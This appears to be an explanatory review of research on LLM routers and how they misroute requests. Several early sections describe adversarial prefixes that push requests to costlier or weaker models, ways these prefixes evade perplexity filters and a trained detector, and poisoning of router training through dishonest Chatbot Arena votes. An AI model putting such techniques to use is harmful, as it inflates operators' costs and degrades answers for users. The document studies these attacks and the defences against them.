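None of these routers follows instructions, not even the Llama one. They score a sentence about complexity like any other text, and it may resemble the training requests on which weak models did well. A user who truthfully says that a maths problem is difficult could therefore get the weak model because of that sentence, and would have no way of knowing. Some commercial products do respond to explicit wishes such as "think hard".

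### Routers the attacker can't inspect

The search needs the router's score, which a company can keep secret. An attacker can instead build a prefix on a different router and hope that it transfers. When Shafran and colleagues built prefixes on each of the four RouteLLM designs and used them on the other three, the average upgrade rate was 57% on MMLU and 73% on GSM8K. The rate varied widely between pairs of routers. On MMLU, a prefix built on the matrix factorization router upgraded 82% of weak-bound requests on the similarity-weighted router, while one built on BERT upgraded only 16% on the matrix factorization router. Lengthening the prefix from 10 tokens to 50 raised the overall average from 70% to 84%.

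These four routers learned from the same data, which probably helped. Commercial routers are a tougher test, and Shafran and colleagues tried the same 40 prefixes on three of them in late 2024, using the MT-Bench questions:

- Unify let the researchers tune the split between GPT-4o and Mixtral to roughly half and half. The prefixes moved 79–91% of the weak-bound requests up, depending on which RouteLLM design they came from, and the bill for the 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23.
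- OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama-3-70b and the rest to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 prefixes moved all of them to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other prefixes changed nothing.
- Not Diamond already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o. The prefixes moved 15–21% of the remainder up, but that remainder was only about 13 questions.

Having few requests left to move explains only part of Not Diamond's resistance. With o1-mini as the strong model, it sent 46% of the questions to Mixtral, and the prefixes still moved only 13–16% of those to o1-mini. They also moved a few requests from o1-mini to Mixtral. Nobody outside these companies knows why the prefixes worked on one router and mostly failed on another, and all three routers may have changed since the tests.

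Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, use a prefix in ordinary English instead of gibberish. They noticed that high-scoring requests tend to have long sentences, a formal structure, and words such as "instruction" and "definition". They had GPT-4o extract these features from a set of high-scoring requests and turn them into a prefix that makes a simple question sound like part of an elaborate task.

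When Zhang and colleagues tested this method on GSM8K, the readable prefixes sent many problems to the strong model that would otherwise have gone to the weak one: 90% on the BERT router, 79% on the similarity-weighted one, 63% on matrix factorization and 41% on Llama. Gibberish found by searching on each router's own score moved 86–99%. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the readable method works, because the method is meant for attackers who know nothing about the target, but Zhang and colleagues picked its high-scoring example requests with the same four routers they then attacked.

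Lin and colleagues conclude that routers with neural networks are the easiest to mislead, with success rates of up to 73%, and that routers without training, such as the similarity-weighted design, are the most robust. But Shafran and colleagues' prefixes succeeded on the similarity-weighted router 90–100% of the time. The results most likely differ because Shafran and colleagues could use that router's own scores in their search for prefixes. A design without trained parameters may resist text written for other routers, but it offers little protection once an attacker can see its scores.

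An attacker can also interfere before the router is trained. RouteLLM and similar systems learn from public votes on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote. Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker who submits dishonest ratings on prompts containing a chosen phrase, so that a router trained on those ratings would send requests with that phrase to a particular model and route other requests normally. The attack worked up to 98% of the time on neural routers. Because the votes record people's preferences, dishonest votes are hard to distinguish from unusual ones. The attack requires the developer to train on the poisoned votes, so a company that trains its router only on its own graded answers would not be exposed.

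### Pushing hard requests down

To send requests to the weak model, the attacker runs the same search but keeps the versions with the lowest score. Shafran and colleagues tried this briefly, and Zhang and colleagues studied it in more detail with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. Both groups used GSM8K and had the routers send about half of the problems to each model. The table shows what share of the problems bound for the strong model ended up with the weak one, and what happened to accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' test:

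| Router | Moved down (Shafran and colleagues) | Moved down (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 48% | 71.4% | 38.0 → 21.5 |
| Matrix factorization | 78% | 94.8% | 38.0 → 15.1 |
| BERT | 80% | 74.2% | 34.0 → 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 10.4% | 33.0 → 33.8 |

On their own, Mixtral solved 14 of the 100 problems and GPT-4o solved 58. Under attack, the matrix factorization router therefore did hardly better than Mixtral alone. It lost about 23 correct answers per 100 problems, nearly all through under-routing.

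Before the attack, the four routers scored between 33 and 38, while randomly sending half of the problems to each model would give an expected score of 36. With only 100 problems, none of the routers was clearly better than a random one, which agrees with what Ong and colleagues found for GSM8K when they trained on Arena votes alone. The drop in scores after the attack can therefore be explained by how many problems went to GPT-4o, without any change in how well the routers chose them. With 97.4% of the problems on Mixtral, as in the matrix factorization case, a random split would also be expected to score 15.1.

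Readable prefixes can change where the Llama router sends a problem, although it looks immune in the table, which covers only gibberish prefixes. With a readable prefix, 29.8% of the problems it would have sent to the strong model went to the weak one instead, and accuracy fell from 33.0 to 25.7. On the other three routers, readable prefixes did less harm than gibberish.

Outside GSM8K, pushing requests down to the weak model was mostly less successful. Zhang and colleagues' success rates stayed below 60% in most cases and never reached 100%. On the Llama router, the attack could backfire. Gibberish meant to lower the score reduced the weak model's share from 50% to 32.5% on MMLU and to 42.9% on MT-Bench. Shafran and colleagues also found this on the Llama router, where their downward prefixes moved 5% of the MMLU questions bound for the strong model to the weak one, but moved 55% of those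 bound for the weak model to the strong one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding text tends to make a request look more complex, especially if the text contains rare words. This helps an attacker who wants to escalate a request, but one who wants the weak model has to overcome it. The search method makes reaching the weak model harder still because it scores the prefix alone, and a prefix that looks simple by itself can make a request look stranger once the two are joined.

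The matrix factorization router seems to be an exception. On every benchmark, every kind of prefix that Zhang and colleagues tried moved at least 54% of the requests this router would have sent to the strong model to the weak one. Random tokens moved fewer MMLU requests to the strong model on this router than on any other tested, and a plain statement that the request was complex sent all the maths problems to the weak model. These results would make sense if added text often lowers this router's score, though neither group tested that directly.

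#### Are difficult requests more exposed?

The most troubling suggestion in these papers is that hard requests may be easier than simple ones to divert to the weak model by changing their wording. Zhang and colleagues suspect this because GSM8K was the most vulnerable of their three benchmarks and also had the highest median score on three of the four routers. They take a high score as a sign of difficulty.

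This evidence is thin because it compares three sets of questions that differ in subject, length and format as well as difficulty, and nobody compared hard and easy problems within one set. A high score may also mean only that a request looks like maths. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested a router of the same type as RouteLLM's Llama design and found that it sent every one of a set of simple maths problems to the strong model. The BERT router doesn't fit the pattern. Its median score was higher on MMLU than on GSM8K, yet of the requests it would have sent to the strong model, Shafran and colleagues moved 80% of the GSM8K problems to the weak model and only 50% of the MMLU questions.

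The harm falls on hard requests for a more basic reason. An easy request rerouted to the weak model still gets a good answer, so this rerouting harms only the requests that needed the strong model, whether or not they are easier to reroute.

### Filtering the text

Like the router itself, a defence has to be cheap to run, and the cheapest option is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose. Shafran and colleagues measured it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For GSM8K problems and prefixes made for the similarity-weighted router, a cut-off of 55 caught 97% of the altered requests and flagged 3% of the normal ones.

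They then changed the search to also keep the prefix's perplexity close to that of normal requests. In the case they show, the same cut-off of 55 now caught none of the altered requests. Across ten such prefixes, the filter could still separate altered from normal GSM8K problems somewhat better than chance, but on MT-Bench and MMLU its performance was close to chance.

Evading the filter weakened the attack by widely varying amounts. The upgrade rate for the similarity-weighted router fell from 90% to 59% on MMLU, while the rate for the matrix factorization router fell only from 100% to 98% on GSM8K.

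Readable prefixes pass a perplexity filter without any adjustment. Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 39 for normal GSM8K problems, 44 for those with a readable prefix and 113 for those with a gibberish prefix. To avoid false alarms, they set the cut-off at the highest perplexity found among ordinary requests, and the filter caught none of the readable prefixes.

The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues mention rejecting it or sending it to the weak model, but either choice can hurt an honest user whose request merely looks unusual. The researchers noticed that some valid model answers containing code, lists or equations had abnormally high perplexity, and requests with such content may well have it too. If so, a filter that sends flagged requests to the weak model will misroute some of the technical requests that most need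 the strong one.

Other simple defences work no better. A language model could inspect or rephrase each request before the router scores it, but the operator would pay for an extra model call per request, and rephrasing can change what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues tried a majority vote among the four RouteLLM routers, but the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because a prefix that works on one of these routers tends to work on the others. They also tried two existing safety filters made for other kinds of attack. One flagged nearly everything, including normal requests, and the other did about as well as guessing.

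### A detector trained on the attacks

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a detector, RerouteGuard, a small neural network that predicts whether two requests belong to the same category, normal or altered. To train it, they collected 11,557 requests that scored low on all four routers and made altered copies by adding prefixes from the three known attack methods. In use, the detector pairs each new request with four normal ones and blocks it if most of the pairs appear mismatched. This takes about 0.009 seconds.

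Comparing pairs was important. A version that judged each request alone did well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of normal MMLU and GSM8K questions as attacks. The version with pairs was right 99–100% of the time on every benchmark and let none of the standard attacks through. The paper reports an average false-alarm rate for this version of below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another.

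The most informative test for honest users covered a separate set of 11,421 requests that scored high on all four routers. RerouteGuard classified 96% of them correctly and mistook about 4% for attacks, which Zhang and colleagues describe as almost no impact. The severity of the problem depends on how common attacks are. If one in a thousand of these requests carries an attacker's prefix, the detector blocks about 40 honest requests for every real attack. Blocking is worse for the user than under-routing because the user gets no answer, although an operator could reduce the harm by sending flagged requests to the weak model instead.

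The high detection rate also applies only to attacks like those in the training data, since the test used new prefixes made with the same three methods. When Zhang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to avoid the detector, an attacker who could see only the detector's output still failed every time. One with full access to its internal workings succeeded 26–32% of the time, depending on the router, down from 86–99% without a detector. That would still be enough to run up a large bill. The results for blocked attacks concern simple requests pushed up to the strong model, so they don't show how well the detector would protect hard requests from being pushed down.

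### Watching the user instead

An operator can also look for accounts whose requests go to the strong model unusually often, regardless of wording. Shafran and colleagues suggest giving such users their own threshold, adjusted so that a steady share of their requests goes to that model. This would work against any prefix, including new ones.

A user with many escalated requests may just have difficult work. Take a mathematician whose requests need the strong model 80% of the time, on a service that escalates 20% of each user's requests. If the service raises her threshold until only 20% of her requests are escalated, at least three-quarters of those that need the strong model go to the weak one. An attacker can also open a new account whenever the old one attracts attention. Shafran and colleagues point out that heavy use can be innocent, and that a system that needs to observe a user first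 can't judge an account that has sent only one request.

The remaining option is to route some requests by a fixed rule instead of by the score. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend this for any group of requests that must have the strong model, and they list the injection of text into routing signals among the practical risks of routing. A hospital, for instance, could send everything from its medication-checking form to the strong model. Adding a prefix could not then send those requests to a weaker model, provided that the rule depends on which form the request came from and not on another classifier that reads the text. The rule costs more because the form's easy questions also go to the strong model, and it doesn't protect hard questions typed into the general chat box.

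## Why do routers mistake hard requests for simple ones when nobody interferes?

The weaknesses that attackers exploit also cause errors on ordinary traffic. The weak model may be the correct label for so many training examples that a router can achieve high accuracy by always choosing it. The router may also respond to a request's subject instead of its difficulty. Often the request's text isn't enough to predict whether a model will fail. These same weaknesses can also send easy requests to the strong model. Which error is more common depends on what the router learns to predict and on the budget.

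### Labels that mostly name the smallest model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran 51,689 requests from six benchmarks on four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. An LLM judge graded every answer 0, 1 or 2. The oracle label for a request was the smallest model whose answer earned a 2.

The three routers were trained only on Alpaca, a collection of mostly short instructions. Of the 12,000 training examples, 79.3% were labelled for the smallest model, 10.0% for the second, 6.5% for the third and 4.2% for the largest. Two of the routers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used simple features such as length, punctuation and question words. The third was DistilBERT, a small language model that processes the whole text.

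On 3,000 test requests, all three routers agreed with the label 79.3–79.4% of the time, and always picking the smallest model would have matched it 79.3% of the time. The two simple routers identified none of the requests that needed a larger model. DistilBERT identified 3.6% of those labelled for the third size and none of those labelled for the other larger sizes. For one router, Garg and Sagtani count 621 under-routing errors and one over-routing error. Those 621 errors equal 20.7% of the test requests, the same share that was labelled for a larger model, so that router missed every one of them.

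Two controls show that the requests themselves contributed little. Accuracy was 79.3% both when Garg and Sagtani replaced the features with random numbers and when they shuffled the labels so that these no longer matched the requests. They conclude that the label frequencies alone caused the collapse, which is slightly too strong, because features that separated hard requests from easy ones could have overcome the same frequencies. The features they used carried only a faint signal. With extra weight on the rare labels, the logistic regression identified 31% of each group on average, compared with 25% by chance.

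#### Why "simple" is the best guess

The routers learned by minimising cross-entropy. For each training request, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the router gave to the correct label. If the features reveal nothing, the router can only give every request the same four probabilities, and the average loss is lowest when they equal the label frequencies:

−(0.793 ln 0.793 + 0.100 ln 0.100 + 0.065 ln 0.065 + 0.042 ln 0.042) ≈ 0.73

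Assigning each of the four models a probability of 25% would produce a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. The router picks the most probable label, which is always the smallest model. This choice also produces the fewest mistakes. It is wrong for 20.7% of requests, whereas drawing labels at random in proportion to their frequency would be wrong for about 36%.

Useful features have to outweigh this initial advantage. If a phrase tends to appear in difficult requests, it must be about 19 times as common among requests labelled for the largest model as among those labelled for the smallest (79.3 divided by 4.2) before the largest model becomes the better guess. A phrase that is ten times as common is strong evidence of difficulty, but the router would still choose the smallest model. The loss also doesn't depend on the consequences of an error, so a wrong answer to a medical question counts no more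 than an unnecessary call to the large model.

Some of the labels that named the smallest model probably belonged to the hardest requests. All 12,000 training requests had one of the four labels, although no model earned full marks on 13.4% of Alpaca. The smallest model earned them on 66.4%. Together these make 79.8%, almost exactly the share of labels that named the smallest model, so Garg and Sagtani probably gave the unsolved requests that label too. Sending such a request to the smallest model isn't under-routing, but as a training example it associates the features of very hard requests with the label for easy ones. (Errors in the judge's grades distort the labels further.)

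#### The same habit on medical questions

The router's accuracy fell from about 79% on Alpaca to 39% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The smallest model alone scores between 38% and 43% on MedQA, depending on how the answers are graded, so the router was evidently still choosing it for almost everything. This did little harm on Alpaca's short instructions. On MedQA, however, the largest model scores 83% by exact match, so the service missed about half of the questions it could have answered.

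One of these questions was about the recommended supplement for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "D. Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

These results come from one model family with its thinking mode switched off, and from one unusually lopsided training set. Across all six benchmarks, the smallest model was the cheapest adequate one for only 50.3% of requests, so a larger share of the training examples would have favored the other models if the router had been trained on the full collection.

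### Subject in place of difficulty

The usual router benchmarks contain mainly demanding questions, so a router that sends all maths to the strong model can appear to recognise difficulty. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* introduces the DSC benchmark (for Diverse, Simple and Categorized) to distinguish routing by subject from routing by difficulty. Much of it consists of requests that a weak model answers as well as a strong one, sorted by subject. They include 50 single-operation sums, 50 beginner programming exercises, 540 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode and 100 plain translation requests. A router that responds to difficulty should send most of these to the weak model. The benchmark also has 50 harmful prompts and ordinary chat requests of 17 kinds.

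Kassem and colleagues tested three RouteLLM designs, with GPT-4o as the strong model, and two routers from Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models. One Bedrock router chose between two Llama 3 models and the other between two Claude models. The table shows the percentage of requests that went to the strong model:

| Router | Simple sums | Beginner code | Easy LeetCode | Translation | MT-Bench writing | Harmful prompts |
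|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT | 98 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 92 | 100 | 97.9 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 70 | 32 | 24 | 65.3 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 64 | 30 | 7 | 79.5 | 70 | 10 |

The RouteLLM designs sent almost every simple sum to GPT-4o, the strong model, partly because Kassem and colleagues kept the default threshold, and a threshold calibrated on chat sends nearly all maths to the strong model. But a different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. As the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the strong model's share of MT-Bench's maths questions fell from 100% to 0%, because their scores are so close together that a modest change switches all of them to the other model. Raising the threshold also sent more requests of other kinds, such as role-play, to the weak model.

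The clearest evidence that routers judge difficulty by subject comes from an experiment by Kassem and colleagues. They took requests about writing, science and role-play that had gone to the weak model and added terms from maths or programming. On average, 98% of these requests then went to the strong model, although the underlying task was the same.

Most of the benchmark is easy, so it mainly reveals over-routing and shows less about hard requests in subjects that score low. The matrix factorization router sent 80% of the MT-Bench writing questions to the weak model, but Kassem and colleagues didn't measure how many of the answers were worse as a result.

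The same router sent 48 of the 50 harmful prompts to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful prompt in the test, while GPT-4o refused all of those written in plain language. If refusing is the correct response, this is under-routing in almost every case. For 45 of those 48 prompts, the researchers found close matches in the router's training data. They suspect that the training labels are lopsided within individual subjects, which would be a local version of the imbalance in Alpaca. They did not confirm this, which would have required sorting about 100,000 training examples by subject.

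Routers may also use request length as a shortcut, but the evidence from Alpaca is weak. Garg and Sagtani estimated each feature's influence on their router's predictions, found that length mattered most, and concluded that the router sorted requests by length. But removing the length features didn't change its accuracy, and it chose the smallest model almost every time, so it was barely sorting requests.

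Removing shortcuts may not be enough. Wang and colleagues built a two-model router that avoided the faults they had found in commercial routers, including insensitivity to difficulty. With a well-chosen pair of models, the router was still not measurably better than a random one.

### What the text doesn't reveal

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. A perfect router would pick a model that answers correctly whenever the roster contains one, and even the best set-ups trailed it by 10.6 to 29.4 points.

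To find where the gap came from, they called a request hard if no more than about 30% of the models answered it correctly (or no more than three models, in a small roster). They then counted how often a router picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded. These are the averages for 12 routers:

| Benchmark | Share of requests that are hard | Failing choices, hard requests | Failing choices, easy requests | Hard requests' share of the gap |
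|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 13.2% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 64.1% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 8.5% | 65.5% | 5.4% | 53.3% |
| R2-Bench | 16.0% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 68.0% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14.0% | 66.4% | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 43.2% | 57.0% | 10.8% | 80.7% |

Routers picked failing models 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard requests as on easy ones. Part of this gap would exist even if routers chose at random, because fewer models can solve hard requests. If two of nine models can solve a request, a random pick fails 78% of the time. If eight can, it fails 11% of the time, about one-seventh as often.

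On hard requests, the models that answered correctly were spread fairly evenly across the roster, so a good router would have spread its choices too. Instead, the routers chose models in nearly the same proportions as on all requests and strongly favoured the one with the best overall record. They had learned how good each model was on average but little about which one would solve a particular request.

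These tests did not factor in cost, so a router's failing choice could be a strong model that failed on a request where a cheaper one succeeded. The table therefore measures how poorly routers predict success. Poor prediction leads to under-routing only when something else, such as a tight budget, makes the weak model the default.

More elaborate methods didn't predict success any better. A nearest-neighbour router, which relies on similar past requests like RouteLLM's similarity-weighted design, ranked near the top on all five benchmarks. On hard requests, its accuracy was within 1.5 points of the typical trained router's. Two leading routers could choose different models for up to 70% of requests and still score almost the same, because the requests that only one of them solved were split about evenly between the two.

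Lu and colleagues also tested whether the routers just needed better training. They expanded one training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371, used a text-processing network three times as large, and adjusted that network for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, leaving them 13.27 points below a perfect router. Random variation in the labels wasn't the main cause either, since about 93% of the gap remained when the researchers ran every model ten times and used the majority result.

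Another method might extract more information from a request's text, but very different methods, with much more data, all stopped at about the same point. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt, which would make them more like cascades.

Models also fail on different requests from the ones people find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) examines whether a model's internal activity before it starts to answer can predict its success. On maths problems whose difficulty for people was known, the activity clearly reflected that difficulty, even where it no longer predicted the model's failures. With more extended reasoning, the model's own chance of failure became harder to detect. A router that perfectly predicted what people find hard could therefore still send the wrong requests to the weak model. Wang and colleagues expect prediction from the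 text alone to get harder as cheap models improve and take on longer tasks.

### Retraining on the router's own traffic

Retraining a router on real traffic may not correct its mistakes, because that traffic contains answers only from the models the router chose. If a request went to the weak model, the log doesn't show what the strong model would have done. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a router that learns from this kind of data, receiving only the selected model's score and cost after each request.

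Elbakoury and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop, in which past routing decisions become training data and reinforce the original misjudgment. Suppose a router sends 90 of 100 hard requests to the weak model, which fails on 60 of them, and users complain about 20 of those failures. If the operator counts silence as success, the log shows 70 successes out of 90 (78%), when the true figure is 30 (33%). A router retrained on this log will keep treating such requests as simple.

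The example depends on failures going unreported. If the operator recorded all 60 failures, retraining would correct the router's estimate of the weak model. The router would still have only ten cases for learning whether the strong model does better, and none if it had sent every request to the weak one. Missing comparisons can also preserve over-routing, because when requests always go to the strong model, the router gets no evidence that the weak one could have handled them. So the loop tends to preserve whichever error the router began with, and unreported failures bias it towards under-routing.

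Statisticians call the underlying problem selective labels. For example, a bank only learns whether applicants will repay if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on those applicants alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed, because its data contain no bad outcomes.

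The loop has been proposed as a cause of under-routing in routers, but its effect has not yet been measured. The closest experiment is in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which repeatedly retrained a router that chose between a fast and a slow mode of one small model. For each problem, the router chose a mode at random five times, and the mode that produced the best answer became the new label. Each mode had at least a 10% chance of being chosen, so the router still received evidence about both. The experiment also tested whether statistical estimates remained reliable during retraining, but did not measure how often hard problems went to the fast mode.

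Moslem and Kelleher warn that routers that learn from live feedback can entrench early biases. They also describe a method that learns from ordinary logs and corrects for how past routing selected the cases. Such corrections work only if some similar requests went to each model.

### When routers choose the expensive model instead

Many routers make the opposite mistake. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) describes "routing collapse", in which routers choose the most expensive model more and more often as the budget rises, even when cheaper models would do. *LLMRank* (2025) similarly reports that many routers send most requests to the single best model available at a given cost.

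In this research, the router excludes models whose predicted cost is above a per-request budget, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest. On RouterBench, which has 11 models, several routers sent almost everything to GPT-4 once the budget was high enough. A perfect router that chose the cheapest model when several were equally good used GPT-4 for less than 20% of requests. The routers overused GPT-4 even on their training requests, so unfamiliar traffic can't be the main reason for the overuse.

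The original explanation, as Moslem and Kelleher summarise it, was that models often have nearly equal predicted scores, so a small error can change which one wins. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), a revised version of the paper that gave this explanation, shows that this explanation isn't sufficient. When Lai, Chen and Ye added random errors to the scores of equally good models, the more expensive one won only about half the time. When they also gave each model a small bonus for its average ability, the expensive model won 68–79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Assigning the same bonuses to models at random brought the figure back to about 50%.

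They then split the scores of trained routers into two parts: each model's average score over all requests, and the amount by which its score for a particular request differed from that average. The table shows how often each type of router preferred the more expensive of two equally good models:

| What the router learns | Full score | Average only | Request-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
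| To predict each model's quality (regression) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| To copy results from similar requests (nearest neighbour) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| To rank models in pairs | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| To name the winning model (classification) | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

The preference for expensive models came almost entirely from the averages. Removing the averages isn't a good solution, because they also contain information about which models are better. Without them, routers overspent less but often chose models that gave worse answers.

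Lai and colleagues also trained a router to prefer the cheaper model in a tie. On RouterBench, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89.1% of GPT-4's cost, compared with 89.3% without the tie rule. On the other three benchmarks, the rule saved only 1 to 1.5 points. Most of the improvement over earlier routers must therefore have come from other parts of the design.

#### What decides the direction

The findings on Alpaca and RouterBench can both be right. A router that can't distinguish between requests falls back on what is usually true, and that depends on what it predicts. If it predicts each model's quality, the strongest model usually looks best. A classification router, which predicts the cheapest adequate model, usually picks the most common label, and on Alpaca that was the smallest model. Lai and colleagues note that a classifier's preferences depend on how the developer constructs the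 labels and resolves ties, and on how common each label is. Garg and Sagtani resolved every tie in their labels in favour of the smaller model.

One comparison by Lai and colleagues shows the effect on a single set of models. They trained a classifier to pick the cheapest of the best-performing models for each request, and gave more weight to examples in which that model was cheap. Its accuracy on RouterBench did not exceed 57% at any budget, while most other routers reached about 80%. Even when the budget allowed for GPT-4, the classifier must have sent many requests to models that failed where GPT-4 would have succeeded.

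The budget has its own effect when, as in RouteLLM, the operator fixes the share of traffic that goes to the strong model. Suppose 20% of requests need that model, the weak model can handle the rest, and the router's score is uninformative. The errors, as shares of all traffic, are then:

| Sent to the strong model | Under-routed | Over-routed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% | 16% |
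| 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 95% | 1% | 76% |

The router's score is equally uninformative in every row, but the router mostly under-routes on a tight budget and mostly over-routes on a generous one. A better score would reduce both errors, but the budget limits by how much. If 20% of requests need the strong model and the operator pays for only 5% to reach it, even a perfect router has to send the other 15% to the weak one.

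## Can an accurate router still be rewarded for sending the hardest requests to the cheap model?

A router can correctly predict every model's chance of success and still send the hardest requests to the weak model. This behaviour comes from the router's objective rather than from poor prediction, which caused most of the errors in the previous section. Developers usually judge a router by how many correct answers it delivers for its cost. On the hardest requests, the strong model adds few correct answers because it usually fails too.

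### Accuracy minus a price for cost

Many routers choose the model with the highest q − λc, where q is the model's predicted chance of answering the request correctly, c is the predicted cost of its answer, and λ is how much accuracy the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. The router ignores cost when λ is zero and moves towards the cheapest model as λ rises.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves that for any average budget, some value of λ makes this rule optimal, provided that the predictions are right and the router splits ties in the correct proportion. In the paper's example, two models cost 0.9 and 1, and λ is 1. On maths requests, their predicted qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, so they score −0.1 and −0.5 and the first model answers. On code requests, the qualities are reversed and the second model answers. On generic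 requests, the predicted qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, so the scores are equal, and the router picks the first model 70% of the time.

With one weak and one strong model, the rule becomes a comparison of differences. The router escalates if

q(strong) − q(weak) > λ × (c(strong) − c(weak)).

The left side is the gain in accuracy from escalation, and the right side is the extra cost converted into units of accuracy. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for cascades, with a constant extra cost. The decision depends on how much more likely the weak model is to fail than the strong one, not on the weak model's chance of failure alone.

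The usual way to compare routers follows the same logic. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one set-up as Pareto-dominating another if it is at least as accurate and costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. A router with 80% accuracy at $10 dominates one with 78% at $12, but not one with 85% at $30. The set-ups that no other set-up dominates form the Pareto frontier. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) considers a router worth having only if it beats a random one. All these comparisons use average accuracy and average cost, so they don't show which requests went to the strong model.

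### Why the gain peaks in the middle

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for scoring human tests, shows how the gain depends on difficulty. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Researchers now also apply it to language models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), for instance, describes it as the simplest way to separate a model's ability from an item's difficulty.

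Wang and colleagues fitted the model to their 26 language models and found that its predicted success rates matched the observed ones well. The difficulties it estimates have no upper or lower limit, unlike the share of models that fail a request, but both measures rank requests in the same order.

If the strong model has ability θ1 and the weak one θ2, the gain from escalation is

σ(θ1 − d) − σ(θ2 − d).

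Both success rates fall as d rises, so the gain grows while the weak model's rate falls faster and shrinks once the strong model's rate falls faster. The slope of σ at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is the same at x and −x and gets smaller further from zero. The two rates therefore fall equally fast when d is halfway between θ1 and θ2, so the gain peaks at d = (θ1 + θ2)/2. It approaches zero far from that point in either direction.

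With θ1 = 2 and θ2 = 0, the peak is at d = 1:

| Difficulty d | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.04 |

Suppose the extra cost of the strong model, multiplied by λ, is 0.2 for every request. The router then escalates requests with difficulties between about −1.1 and 3.1, and sends everything easier or harder to the weak model. If the operator lowers λ, the router starts escalating requests at d = −2 well before those at d = 5, although the weak model already solves 88% of requests at d = −2. The strong model is about seven times as likely as the weak model to succeed at d = 5, but the objective uses the difference between their success probabilities rather than the ratio, and that difference is smaller at d = 5 than at d = −2.

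The peak's position depends on the strong model's ability. If that ability rises from 2 to 6, the peak moves to d = 3 and the gain at d = 5 increases from 0.04 to 0.72. So the objective discourages escalating hard requests only when they are too hard for the strong model as well, and a better strong model can make some of them the most worth escalating.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without the Rasch model. It argues that both models get easy requests right, only the large model gets moderately hard ones right, and both get the hardest ones wrong, so a router that escalates the hardest requests first starts with those that escalation won't fix. The paper's measurements support this conclusion less well than its argument does. When GSM8K problems were ranked by the number of calculation steps in the solution,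 a problem that escalation would fix ranked above one that it wouldn't 52.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second score, designed to allow for escalation helping most on moderately hard problems, did no better, at 49.9%, so the number of steps is probably a poor predictor of which of these problems escalation would fix.

### Escalating one band at a time

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 800 benchmark requests covering coding, maths, office work and other fields. They divided the requests into five equal bands by difficulty. A cheap model, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, answered four of the bands, and Claude Opus 5 at high effort answered the remaining one. They compared how overall accuracy and cost changed depending on which band went to Claude Opus 5.

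Escalating the second-hardest band gave 6.3 percentage points higher accuracy than escalating the hardest band, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. That is about 50 more correct answers from the same 160 escalations. The middle and second-hardest bands were Pareto-efficient, but the hardest band was not.

Part of this result follows from how Wang and colleagues measure difficulty. A request that all 26 models fail has the highest possible difficulty, and escalating it can't help because Opus 5 is one of the 26. The experiment still shows that such requests, and others nearly as hard, make up enough of the hardest fifth to affect the result.

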